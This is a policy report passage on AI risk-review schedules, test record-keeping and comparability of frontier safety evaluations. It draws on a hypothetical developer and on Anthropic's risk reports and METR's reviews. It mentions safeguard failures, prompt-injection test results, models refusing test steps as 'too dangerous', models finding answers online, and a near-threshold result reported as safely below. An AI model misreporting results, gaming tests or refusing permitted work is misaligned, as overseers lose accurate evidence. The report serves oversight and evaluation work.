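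California's shortest reporting cycle covers models that a company uses internally. Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. New York will require similar summaries. These summaries matter because a company can use a model for its own research long before the public hears of it. For example, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic revealed in August 2026 that it had an unreleased system, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

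The California duty has two weak points. First, the developer may replace the three-month cycle with "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing, and the law does not define "reasonable". Second, the developer must send a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that assessed nothing new that quarter may have little to send.

### How far a model can move in a year

On November 20, 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the "time horizons" of AI models were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

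If the doubling every 3.6 months continues, growth over m months is a factor of 2^(m/3.6). The table shows the results for the three reporting cycles, starting from 27 hours.

| Interval | Duty with that interval | Growth | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Internal-use summaries in California | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | Model Report updates in the EU | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
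| 12 months | Framework reviews in California, New York and the EU | 10 times | 272 hours |

By this measure, between one yearly framework review and the next, models would go from handling about three days of skilled work to handling nearly seven weeks of it. Only the three-month review cycle is shorter than the time this horizon takes to double. In the 23 months that a lenient reading of the state laws allows, the horizon would grow about 84-fold, though a trend projected that far ahead is unreliable.

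However, a tenfold rise in a model's time horizon does not mean a tenfold rise in risk. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR concentrates on software tasks because they have clear criteria for success. METR fits a curve to each model's chance of success on tasks of different lengths, and the time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. At 80%, the same curve always gives a much shorter time. Neither figure shows whether a model would help someone make a weapon, whether it tends to deceive its users, or whether the company's safeguards work.

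A danger threshold can also lie at any point as capability rises. L4 needed only two more networks to reach half of the full 40. A slightly better model might manage that, but a much better one might still fail on networks that need a skill it lacks. The doubling figure does show how quickly the evidence behind a review goes out of date. By its second review, Larkfield would be selling models far stronger than those its first review described.

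### How Anthropic reviews itself

Anthropic reviews its risks more often than any of these laws requires developers to review their frameworks. It publishes a long risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE. The first came out in February 2026. The second, a 186-page report published on August 14, covered the period up to July 15.

Anthropic's August report shows what a serious self-review can contain. It lists the changes to the company's framework since the last report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. It also describes how Anthropic reviews a model before using it internally, and includes a critique by Claude, Anthropic's own AI, of the company's assessment of misaligned models.

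ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) compares the two reports and finds that two of the four risk categories had moved up, though none was above "low". The risk from misaligned models rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated AI research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because models now did so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. An adequacy review has to catch this kind of problem, because a threshold is useless if its test no longer works.

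The other category that moved up was help with known chemical and biological weapons, mainly because of a failure in safeguards rather than what the models could do. Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had not noticed the gap when it gave itself a better rating in February. It missed this simple failure in a long and detailed report because it assumed the filters were on and did not check.

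Anthropic's framework contains an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to the summary of the July version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model crosses this threshold when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate reached before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

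In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its best guess there was slightly under two, and it suspected this was too high, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated from one of its leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

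In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. The dispute was over the early warning threshold, which the evaluators thought it plausible the models had already crossed.

Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The mistake was to take an uncertain estimate close to the threshold and state plainly that the company was below it. Larkfield's managers did the same with "cyber: 45%, below threshold". A reviewer should be most suspicious of results just below a threshold, because a small error there changes what the company has to do.

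The correction also came almost three months after the August report, and until then readers did not know how close the judgment had been. METR published its review on November 5, 113 days after the date to which the August report applied, which is slightly longer than one doubling of the time horizon. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR could check the claim only because Anthropic had given it access to private data for a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

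Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less to work with. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only a report can find a weak step in its argument, but they would probably not find a filter that somebody had left off. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

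METR had also criticised the February report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It pointed out that people are bad at giving calibrated answers to surveys like the one Anthropic had used, and that the company's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's July threshold does cover such a speed-up, which might be a response to the criticism, although the order of events doesn't prove it.

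The February report was also soon out of date. It covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, but by the time METR finished its review, the company had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned readers that neither the report nor its own review applied to that model.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Over the previous few years, BAE Systems, a defence company, had prepared a safety case for Nimrod aircraft for the Ministry of Defence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

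The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the crash for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and the ministry's project team still signed off the work. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

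The Nimrod safety case is useful evidence of what happens when everyone involved already believes the aircraft is safe. The form had a place for every hazard, and people filled it in without resolving the hazards. The safety case was one large project rather than a yearly review, so it offers little evidence about how often reviews should happen.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, fear that AI companies could end up with what safety engineers call "paper safety". Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their frameworks, but much of the research on AI safety cases starts when a model is nearly ready for release. On that approach, a model counts as safe because the developer can't find a problem with it. In aerospace, the argument for safety begins with the design and depends on careful engineering decisions throughout, with tests as one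 step.

Anthropic's August report contains an argument that resembles "safe anyway". Anthropic doubts that its newest models have severe hidden misalignment, partly because of its experience with earlier models. It also cites how it trained the new models and how they behaved in tests, so the comparison with the Nimrod is only partial. But a good record is weaker evidence when each new model differs a lot from the last, so a reviewer should ask every year how strong the argument still is.

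Regulators can also take an easy check from the Nimrod file, where anyone who counted the open hazards would have seen that the work was unfinished. An official with two successive reviews from Larkfield could count the problems that appear in both and ask why nobody has fixed them. The official would first need the reviews, which neither California nor New York requires Larkfield to send.

### Reasons to keep a yearly date

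An event can trigger a review only if somebody notices it. Anthropic's filter gap went unnoticed for months, so it could not have triggered an early assessment under a rule like Measure 1.3. A review on a fixed date happens even when everyone thinks all is well, and it is harder to put off when a release is late and the safety staff are busy. A scheduled review can also miss the problem, as February's report did, but the company still had to return to the subject in August.

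A yearly review works better if a particular person has to sign it. Measure 8.1 of the Code accepts one arrangement in which a board committee oversees risk management and the executives who run research or products manage the risks. An executive who runs neither monitors their work, and someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the system is good enough. At Larkfield, the managers who approved L4 would then not be the only people judging whether they had followed the rule. The state laws let the company choose its own arrangement and only require it to describe its internal governance in its framework.

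Regular reviews also create a dated record. By comparing Anthropic's February and August reports, readers could see that its rating for misaligned models had worsened. The Code requires every framework update to have a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The state laws require less, but the published justification they require for material changes is still useful.

The trail is easy to misread without those explanations. Anthropic called its first risk category "Sabotage" in February and "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August, and it changed two thresholds between those months, so a reader who compares only the ratings may be comparing different things. A report can also change after publication. METR (2026) published two reviews of the February report, one of the existing text and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix on the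 differences.

More frequent reviews would make more work for both the people who read them and the staff who write them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he was sceptical of these reports at first but now thinks they reveal a lot that the company did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. He also notes that each one means another 186 pages to read. If a company had to produce a report like that every month, its staff would have less time for the tests themselves and would probably start copying the previous month's text.

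A year is a reasonable interval for reviewing things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release or whether staff feel able to report a problem, but it is too long for thresholds and tests. Each time Larkfield trains a stronger model, it should ask whether the 40 practice networks are still hard enough, and it could check daily that its filters are on.

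## What must a record contain for an outsider to check a test?

At their yearly review, Larkfield's managers could find the engineer's chat message about the crashed servers. An outsider who examines the L4 test two years later may have only the files. What the files need to contain depends on how the outsider wants to check the result.

The easiest check is to reread the transcripts, which would show connection errors in 20 of L4's 200 runs. An outsider can also re-score the saved outputs with a better script than Larkfield's, which would give 18 networks out of 36 instead of 18 out of 40. Neither check requires access to L4, but re-running the test requires the model, the practice networks, and the software that connected the model to them.

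Re-running the test is the most expensive check, but it isn't always the most informative. If the servers stayed up the second time, the outsider would get a new score without learning why the old one was different. Reading and re-scoring the transcripts can explain the old score, but only if the transcripts are genuine. Neither check can show what L4 would have done with better tools.

### What to keep for each check

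In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide a test's log into what the model received, what it did step by step, and what it submitted at the end. They also want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision, because grading often introduces errors. The table adds the other items an outsider would need. "Scaffolding" is the software around a model that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it.

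| Item | What to keep | Re-reading | Re-scoring | Re-running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Full logs, including reasoning, tool outputs and error messages | Needed | Needed | For comparison |
| Tasks | The questions or practice networks, with correct answers | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Grading method | Script or rubric, who or what did the grading, each decision | Helpful | Needed | Needed |
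| Excluded runs | Every run left out of the score, and why | Needed | Needed | Helpful |
| Number of attempts | Attempts per task, and how they combine into a score | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Model version | The exact version, and which safeguards were on | Helpful | Not needed | Needed |
| System prompt | The standing instructions given to the model | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Tools and scaffolding | The software, its version and its settings | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
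| Sampling settings | Randomness setting, and limits on length and time | Helpful | Not needed | Needed |
| Elicitation | Prompts tried, extra training, hours spent | Helpful | Not needed | Needed |
| Human baselines | Who took the test, how many, and under what conditions | To interpret the score | To interpret the score | To interpret the score |
| Model and software environment | Working copies of both | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

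Changing only the scaffold can change a safety score substantially. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, with and without a scaffold that splits a job into parts and merges the answers. The share of safe answers was 1 to 38 percentage points lower with the scaffold, depending on the model. A record that gives the score but omits the scaffold could therefore mislead a reader badly about one model and hardly at all about another.

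The answer format matters too. OpenAI gave its model o3 a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. When the test's designers later ran both models on a harder version, which required finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* A reader who saw only the 59% scores would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

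Human baselines, the scores of people on the same test, help readers interpret a model's score. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with people's. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. One of these comparisons was unequal because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

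Some faults show up only in the transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking test with 40 tasks, each run ten times. The scores were unexpectedly low, so the researchers read some of the transcripts and found that models had refused to perform key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. A results file would have made it look as if the models lacked the skill. In other cases, reviewed by Kirgis and colleagues, scores were too high because models had found the answers to hacking challenges in blog posts.

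A complete record must also include the runs that the staff threw out. Dubois and colleagues recommend removing incomplete runs before analysing a set of logs, which is reasonable when the analyst wants clean data, but the staff should keep those runs in the archive and note why they were excluded. If Larkfield's staff had noticed the 20 crashed runs and deleted them, an outsider would find only the other 180 transcripts and might never learn that four networks had gone untested.

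### Why an old test is hard to run again

Companies replace their models every few months. To repeat the L4 test in 2029, Larkfield would need a copy of the tested version's weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. It would also need the code that ran the model, the scaffolding, and the 40 networks with the same security holes. If somebody had updated the server software since the test, L4 might fail to break into a network it once broke into, and the outsider would learn nothing about the original result.

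Tests that use the live internet are even harder to repeat, because websites change and the answers may have leaked since the original test. One remedy is to save the web pages with the test. Anthropic used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents in one of its tests for this reason, according to Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues' *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026).

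An outsider who reran a test with a perfect copy of everything would probably still not get the same result. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and one different word early in a run can change the rest of it. Engineers can reduce this randomness or fix its starting point, but small differences between chips and in how a server groups its requests can still change the output.

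This variation matters most near a threshold. Suppose L4 has an even chance of breaking into each of the 36 sound networks. A fair repeat of the test would then give exactly 18 successes only about 13% of the time, and would put L4 below the threshold about 43% of the time. Real networks differ in difficulty, which would narrow the spread. Still, a Larkfield manager who disliked the recount could order a new run and have a reasonable chance of getting a result below the threshold. Before any repeat, the company should write down how large a difference it would attribute to chance, and it should keep the results of every repeat.

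### Reproducibility in the EU Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines reproducibility as "the ability to obtain consistent model evaluation results" under the same conditions. The word "consistent" allows some random variation, but the definition doesn't specify how much.

The kinds of evidence a company can offer differ greatly in strength. The Code accepts reproduction by a third party, who has done the test again, and also approval by a peer reviewer, who may only have read a description of it. Giving the AI Office the data and code makes it possible to repeat the test, and using public tools makes that easier, but neither shows that anyone has tried. AI Office officials should therefore ask which kind of evidence a company is relying on.

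A wrong result can also be reproducible. If the same four servers crash every time, L4 will score about 45% every time. The Code covers this problem under "internal validity", which requires results to be free from methodological shortcomings that could undermine them. Its examples of evidence include large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions and detailed inspection of transcripts. The Code also says test teams need enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. Larkfield's engineer found such a bug, but nobody fixed it.

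Under the Code, a test should also have "external validity", meaning that its results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. So the record should describe how the test environment differs from the real world. For example, Larkfield might note that nobody was defending its practice networks.

### STREAM, a checklist for chemical and biological tests

A regulator reading a company's report needs a way to tell whether anything is missing. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) provide a checklist for one kind of test, in which a model answers questions or completes tasks from a fixed set related to chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

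STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, which scores would be worrying, a sample question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions, who wrote the answer key, how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Exact model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools |
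| Model performance | 3 | Average and best scores, uncertainty, number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | How people scored, who they were, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, disagreements among staff |

Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a full point. To get half a point for elicitation, for example, a company must state how it prompted the model and which tools it provided. The full point requires much more detail, including the sampling settings and the limits on time and text length. No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only to human graders and others only to automated ones.

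McCaslin and colleagues give credit only for information in the report itself, even if a test's original paper supplies the missing facts. This strict rule saves officials from searching a dozen papers. McCaslin and colleagues also ask companies to state whether they chose their thresholds before or after running the test. Otherwise, a reader can't rule out that Larkfield chose its threshold of "half of the networks" after seeing a result of 45%.

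STREAM measures how well a company describes a test. A badly designed test can score highly if its description is full and honest, and McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to use the standard to judge whether a model is safe. STREAM also covers only the published report, so a company could meet every criterion and still delete the transcripts.

### How real reports score

Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria. OpenAI's report on o3 met, at least in part, 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one biology test and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

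Every report completely failed the same seven criteria. None included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. The missing elicitation details are the most serious gap for a regulator, because a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one.

These scores have limits. All three graders had helped to write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before the standard existed. The graders did send their assessments to the companies for comment. They chose some of the most detailed reports at the time, so a typical report was probably worse. They also had the impression that reporting was improving. The scores therefore reflect good practice in early 2025, and a regulator would need new scores for the system cards of late 2026.

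In a much larger survey, *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps in the results of AI tests in general. They examined 50,461 combinations of a model, a test and a scoring method. In 96.5% of them, the public information lacked at least one of the few settings they considered the minimum for rerunning the test. The randomness setting was missing in 93.9%. For tests in which a model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps, the plan and limits of the test were always missing.

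Developers reported fewer of their test settings than third parties did. In 180 cases, both had published results for the same model on the same test. The third parties reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported 0.0%. Most of these are ordinary ability tests. The survey also covers only what companies make public, so Larkfield might have every setting on file without publishing them. But an outsider can't tell whether a company kept its settings private or never recorded them.

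### A proposal for NeurIPS

NeurIPS is one of the largest machine learning conferences, and many companies present research there. Vishwarupe and colleagues want it to require more evidence when papers make safety claims about frontier models, such as that a model is below a danger threshold. They argue that the field's standards are the reverse of what they should be, because the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to check.

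Under their proposal, authors would list each safety claim, the evidence needed to evaluate it, and what exactly they tested. This last part should state whether they tested the released version or an earlier one, and whether its filters were on. Each claim would then fall into one of three tiers:

| Tier | Who can check the evidence | What the authors may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | A full scientific claim |
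| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified claim |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, too weak to justify a release |

The proposal would start with an addition to the conference's author checklist. In the second year, a panel of five to seven academics and government AI institute staff would review evidence for at most five papers. Labels on published papers and penalties for authors who misuse the tiers would follow in the third year.

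Companies might respond by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the prestige of peer review. That may be true for research papers, but it is a weak answer for system cards. Larkfield, for example, publishes its transparency report on its own website without needing anyone's approval. Five papers a year is also very few compared with the number of safety claims companies make.

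The rule for restricted evidence would be useful outside a conference, though. A regulator could let Larkfield keep its hacking test secret from the public but require it to either show the evidence to someone qualified or stop citing the test as a reason for releasing L4. The company would then have a reason to keep a file that somebody else can check.

### How many transcripts to read

The chance of finding a serious fault depends on how many transcripts are read. If a share *p* of the runs contains the fault, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen transcripts contains it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The EU's Model Report has a minimum of five samples per test. If 4% of runs contain the fault, the chance that none of five transcripts contains it is 0.96⁵, or 82%.

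| Runs with the fault | Chance that five transcripts show one | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance | Needed if the test has only 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 18% | 74 | 62 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 | 155 |

The number of transcripts a reader needs to check is roughly three divided by the fault rate. The numbers in the last column are lower because, in a small file, each transcript read noticeably reduces the number left that could contain the fault. To catch a fault that appears in 1% of transcripts in a test the size of Larkfield's, a reader has to go through more than three quarters of the file, so it makes sense to read all of it.

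By the same calculation, an official who reads five random transcripts and finds nothing wrong can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the fault rate is no higher than 45%. After 74 clean transcripts, that limit falls to about 4%.

These figures hold only if the reader recognises every fault. A reader who notices four out of five would need 93 transcripts instead of 74. The figures also depend on faults occurring independently, but Larkfield's crashes came in blocks of five, one block for each bad server. Reading all five attempts at a few networks would therefore reveal less than reading one attempt at each of many.

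Reading transcripts at random is best for estimating how common a problem is, but a targeted search often finds problems faster. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs with error messages, runs that hit a time or length limit, results close to the pass mark, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. A search for "connection refused" might have found all 20 of Larkfield's crashed runs in seconds. But in Dubois and colleagues' own hacking test, a keyword search missed many refusals because models phrased them in different ways. An inspector should use both random reading and targeted searches, and should choose the transcripts personally instead of accepting the company's selection.

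### Hashes, timestamps and the right version

An inspector also needs to know that the files are the originals. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size, and changing one letter of a transcript produces a completely different hash. As long as the method remains secure, nobody can alter the file and keep the same hash.

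Suppose Larkfield calculates a hash of its test folder on the day the test ends and sends the hash to a regulator, or has an independent service sign and date it. Two years later, an inspector calculates the hash again. If the two match, nobody has changed the folder since that day. The regulator doesn't have to store the folder, and the hash reveals nothing useful about its contents, so this works for weapons tests too.

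The same method can show whether a company tested the version it released. If Larkfield had recorded the hash of L4's weights during testing and again at release, the two hashes would have differed, because the staff tested a version two weeks older than the one on sale. The managers would have had to explain the difference before signing the release memo.

But customers usually reach a frontier model over the internet and can't calculate a hash of weights they never see. An inspector would have to calculate the hash on the company's servers, or rely on special hardware that reports which software it is running. A different hash doesn't show how much the model has changed. A compressed copy that is cheaper to run may behave almost identically, while a little extra training can remove a safeguard.

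People use a model together with its system prompt, filters and settings, so Larkfield should hash these as well as the weights. When Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for its contractors, checking the model's weights would not have revealed the problem.

A hash can't show that a file was accurate. Larkfield's results file would have had a valid date despite its mistake about the crashed servers. A hash also can't show that the folder contains every run. Larkfield could make gaps easier to spot by numbering all 200 planned runs and sending the regulator a hash of the list before the test begins, but this wouldn't reveal a practice test that it ran the week before.

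### What toxicology learned from Industrial Bio-Test

Drug regulators faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Manufacturers paid Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the largest toxicology laboratories in the United States, to test drugs and chemicals on animals, and regulators relied on its reports. In 1976, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors compared reports with the laboratory's own records and found serious discrepancies. Investigators learned that staff had replaced dead animals with new ones without recording it, and had reported measurements that nobody had made. In 1983, a jury convicted three former laboratory officials of fraud.

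The FDA's Good Laboratory Practice rules, which took effect in June 1979, require laboratories to archive their raw data, defined as the original worksheets, notes and other records needed to reconstruct a study and evaluate the report on it. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the old one legible, give a reason, and sign and date the change. A quality assurance unit whose members do not work on the study must monitor it. For studies that last more than four weeks, the laboratory must also keep a sample of each batch of the substance it tested.

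Each of these rules has a fairly close equivalent in AI testing. Transcripts correspond to the raw data, hashes and timestamps to ink and signatures, and a saved copy of the tested model to the stored sample. The drug rules also cover studies that a company abandons or never submits, so a laboratory can't discard the failures. None of the American state laws on frontier AI contains anything like this.

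The comparison has limits. Toxicologists had largely settled their methods by 1978, while AI testers still disagree about what a good test is, and good records can't fix a bad method. The FDA could also refuse to approve a drug when the data behind it were unreliable, which gave laboratories a strong reason to keep their data in order. The archiving periods are also fairly short, in some cases only two years.

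### Cost, privacy and dangerous content

Transcripts take up little storage space. Dubois and colleagues allowed up to 2.5 million tokens, or word fragments, for each run of their hacking test. Even if all 200 of Larkfield's runs reached that limit, the text would take up roughly two gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Reading it would take one person about 25,000 hours, so an inspector would have to rely mainly on samples and automated searches. AI models can do some of the searching, but people have to check a sample of both what the models flag and what they don't.

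Old models are more of a burden to keep. Anyone who steals the weights of L4 can use the model without its safeguards, and every extra copy gives thieves another target. Rerunning the model also takes expensive chips that the company would rather use for something else. A reasonable compromise would be to keep transcripts and grading files for every test, but to keep weights, encrypted and offline, only for versions that the company released or used to justify a release.

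Test records raise privacy problems when a test uses real conversations or when the files name the people who graded the answers. Dubois and colleagues advise removing personal information when preparing logs for analysis. The company should note what it removed, because a reader may otherwise mistake a deletion for a gap in the test. It can replace graders' names with code numbers, so that an inspector can still see whether one grader was much more lenient than the others.

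Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a company may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an independent evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission. This protects the evaluator's questions from the company, but it also means the evaluator may hold the only full set of transcripts. A regulator should therefore ask the evaluator to keep them.

The most sensitive files come from tests on chemical and biological weapons, since a transcript of a model answering well might help someone build one. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company black out the dangerous parts of a sample question and leave enough to show how hard it is. The company can give the full details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in its report. The statement is useful only if it specifies what the body saw, because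 "we reviewed the elicitation" could refer to a two-page summary or a thousand transcripts.

Auditors inside a company face the same conflict between access and security. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that technical material such as logs and code improves an audit but increases the risk of a leak. Their options include different levels of access for different people, time limits, and a "clean room" (a controlled environment for viewing sensitive files). Larkfield could let an inspector search all 200 transcripts on a computer with no internet connection and leave with only notes. If Larkfield blacks out the attack instructions, it should leave the error messages visible, because the inspector would still need them.

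## What can regulators compare when each developer designs its own tests?

Even with perfect records of the L4 test, a regulator couldn't tell whether L4 is better at hacking than a rival's model, because the rival would have built its own practice networks and set its own threshold and rule on attempts. Vishwarupe and colleagues write that twelve leading AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that the frameworks vary substantially in scope and that outside assessments remain limited and "non-standardised".

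Companies can differ in the risks they cover, the thresholds they set, the tasks they use as tests, and how they run and score those tests.

### Four levels of difference

Developers don't all test for the same risks. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks that its safety framework tracks. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. A regulator comparing how the two companies handled persuasion that autumn would have found a threshold only at Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report that tests many models, covers hacking, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. That edition has no category for chemical or biological weapons, which are central to Anthropic's system cards.

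Two companies that worry about the same risk can set their thresholds in different units. Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI research is overall progress at twice the earlier rate. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set its "High" level at a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Nobody has a formula for converting one measure into the other, so a regulator can't tell which threshold is stricter.

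Developers can test for the same danger with very different tasks. In the spring 2025 reports on biological risk, OpenAI scored o3 on virology questions, while Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a trial in which people planned how to acquire a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. A share of correct answers and an improvement in people's plans have no common scale.

Even on identical tasks, results depend on the tools, the number of attempts and whether safeguards are on. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with a US government body in May 2026, under which they may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing without safeguards measures what the model can do rather than what a customer could get out of it.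 Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research on deliberate attacks against models which found that "measurement choices, not attack quality, often drive the reported differences".

Two figures for the same Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, show how much results can vary with the test method. In a public competition in November 2026, people broke the model's safeguards in 11.4% of attempts, according to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website where the security startup Gray Swan publishes its tests of AI models. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 94.3% of cases in another Gray Swan test, which hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. The figures don't contradict each other, because both the attacks and the number of attempts differed, but a regulator who saw them in two companies'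 filings might think they described very different models.

### One attempt or ten

Suppose two more invented companies, Ashby and Corwen, each have a model that breaks into a practice network on 10% of independent attempts. Both companies' frameworks require extra safeguards at a score of 50%. Ashby allows one attempt per network and reports 10%. Corwen allows ten and counts a network as broken into if any attempt succeeds. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so Corwen reports 65%.

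Only Corwen must add the safeguards, although the models are equally good at hacking. Both records are accurate, and an auditor who checked each company against its own rules would find nothing wrong at either.

| Attempts allowed | Reported score | Extra safeguards required? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | No |
| 5 | 41% | No |
| 6 | 47% | No |
| 7 | 52% | Yes |
| 10 | 65% | Yes |
| 50 | 99% | Yes |

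The right number of attempts depends on how many a real attacker could make. One attempt is a fair test if the target would lock an intruder out after a single failure, but fifty may be too few if the intruder could keep trying all night unnoticed. A company interested in reliability might instead count a network only if all ten attempts succeed, and the same model would then score close to zero. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University urged a US standards agency to consider reliability. It is reasonable to measure, but it is the wrong measure for a danger that needs only one success.

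Real networks vary in difficulty, so a regulator cannot convert Corwen's ten-attempt score of 65% into a one-attempt score without knowing how much they vary. If every network were equally hard, the one-attempt score would be 1 − 0.35^(1/10), or 10%, which matches Ashby's figure. But if the model always succeeded on a tenth of the networks and always failed on the rest, it would score 10% with either one attempt or ten. A one-attempt score of 10% is therefore compatible with any ten-attempt score from 10% to 65%.

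The regulator can avoid this problem if it has the result of every attempt on every network. If *c* of *n* attempts on a network succeeded, the chance that *k* of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. A network that the model broke into twice in ten attempts counts as 20% when *k* is 1 and 78% when *k* is 5. Averaging these chances over all the networks gives the score Corwen would have reported under a stricter or looser rule.

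A regulator can use Corwen's logs to work out what one attempt would have given, but can't use Ashby's logs to work out what ten would have given. To get comparable figures, the regulator could ask every company to make at least ten attempts per task and log each one separately. The companies could still choose their own tasks and thresholds.

### When a company replaces its test

A single company's results can also stop being comparable from one year to the next. Suppose Larkfield's next model, L5, breaks into 39 of the 40 practice networks in 2028. The test is now saturated, meaning scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. The staff sensibly build 40 harder networks, and L5 breaks into 12 of them.

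A reader of the yearly results would see 50% for L4 (after the recount) and 30% for L5, and might wrongly conclude that Larkfield's models had become worse at hacking. If Larkfield's framework still requires extra safeguards at "half of the practice networks", L5 also falls below the threshold, and the company may sell it without the safeguards that the weaker L4 needed.

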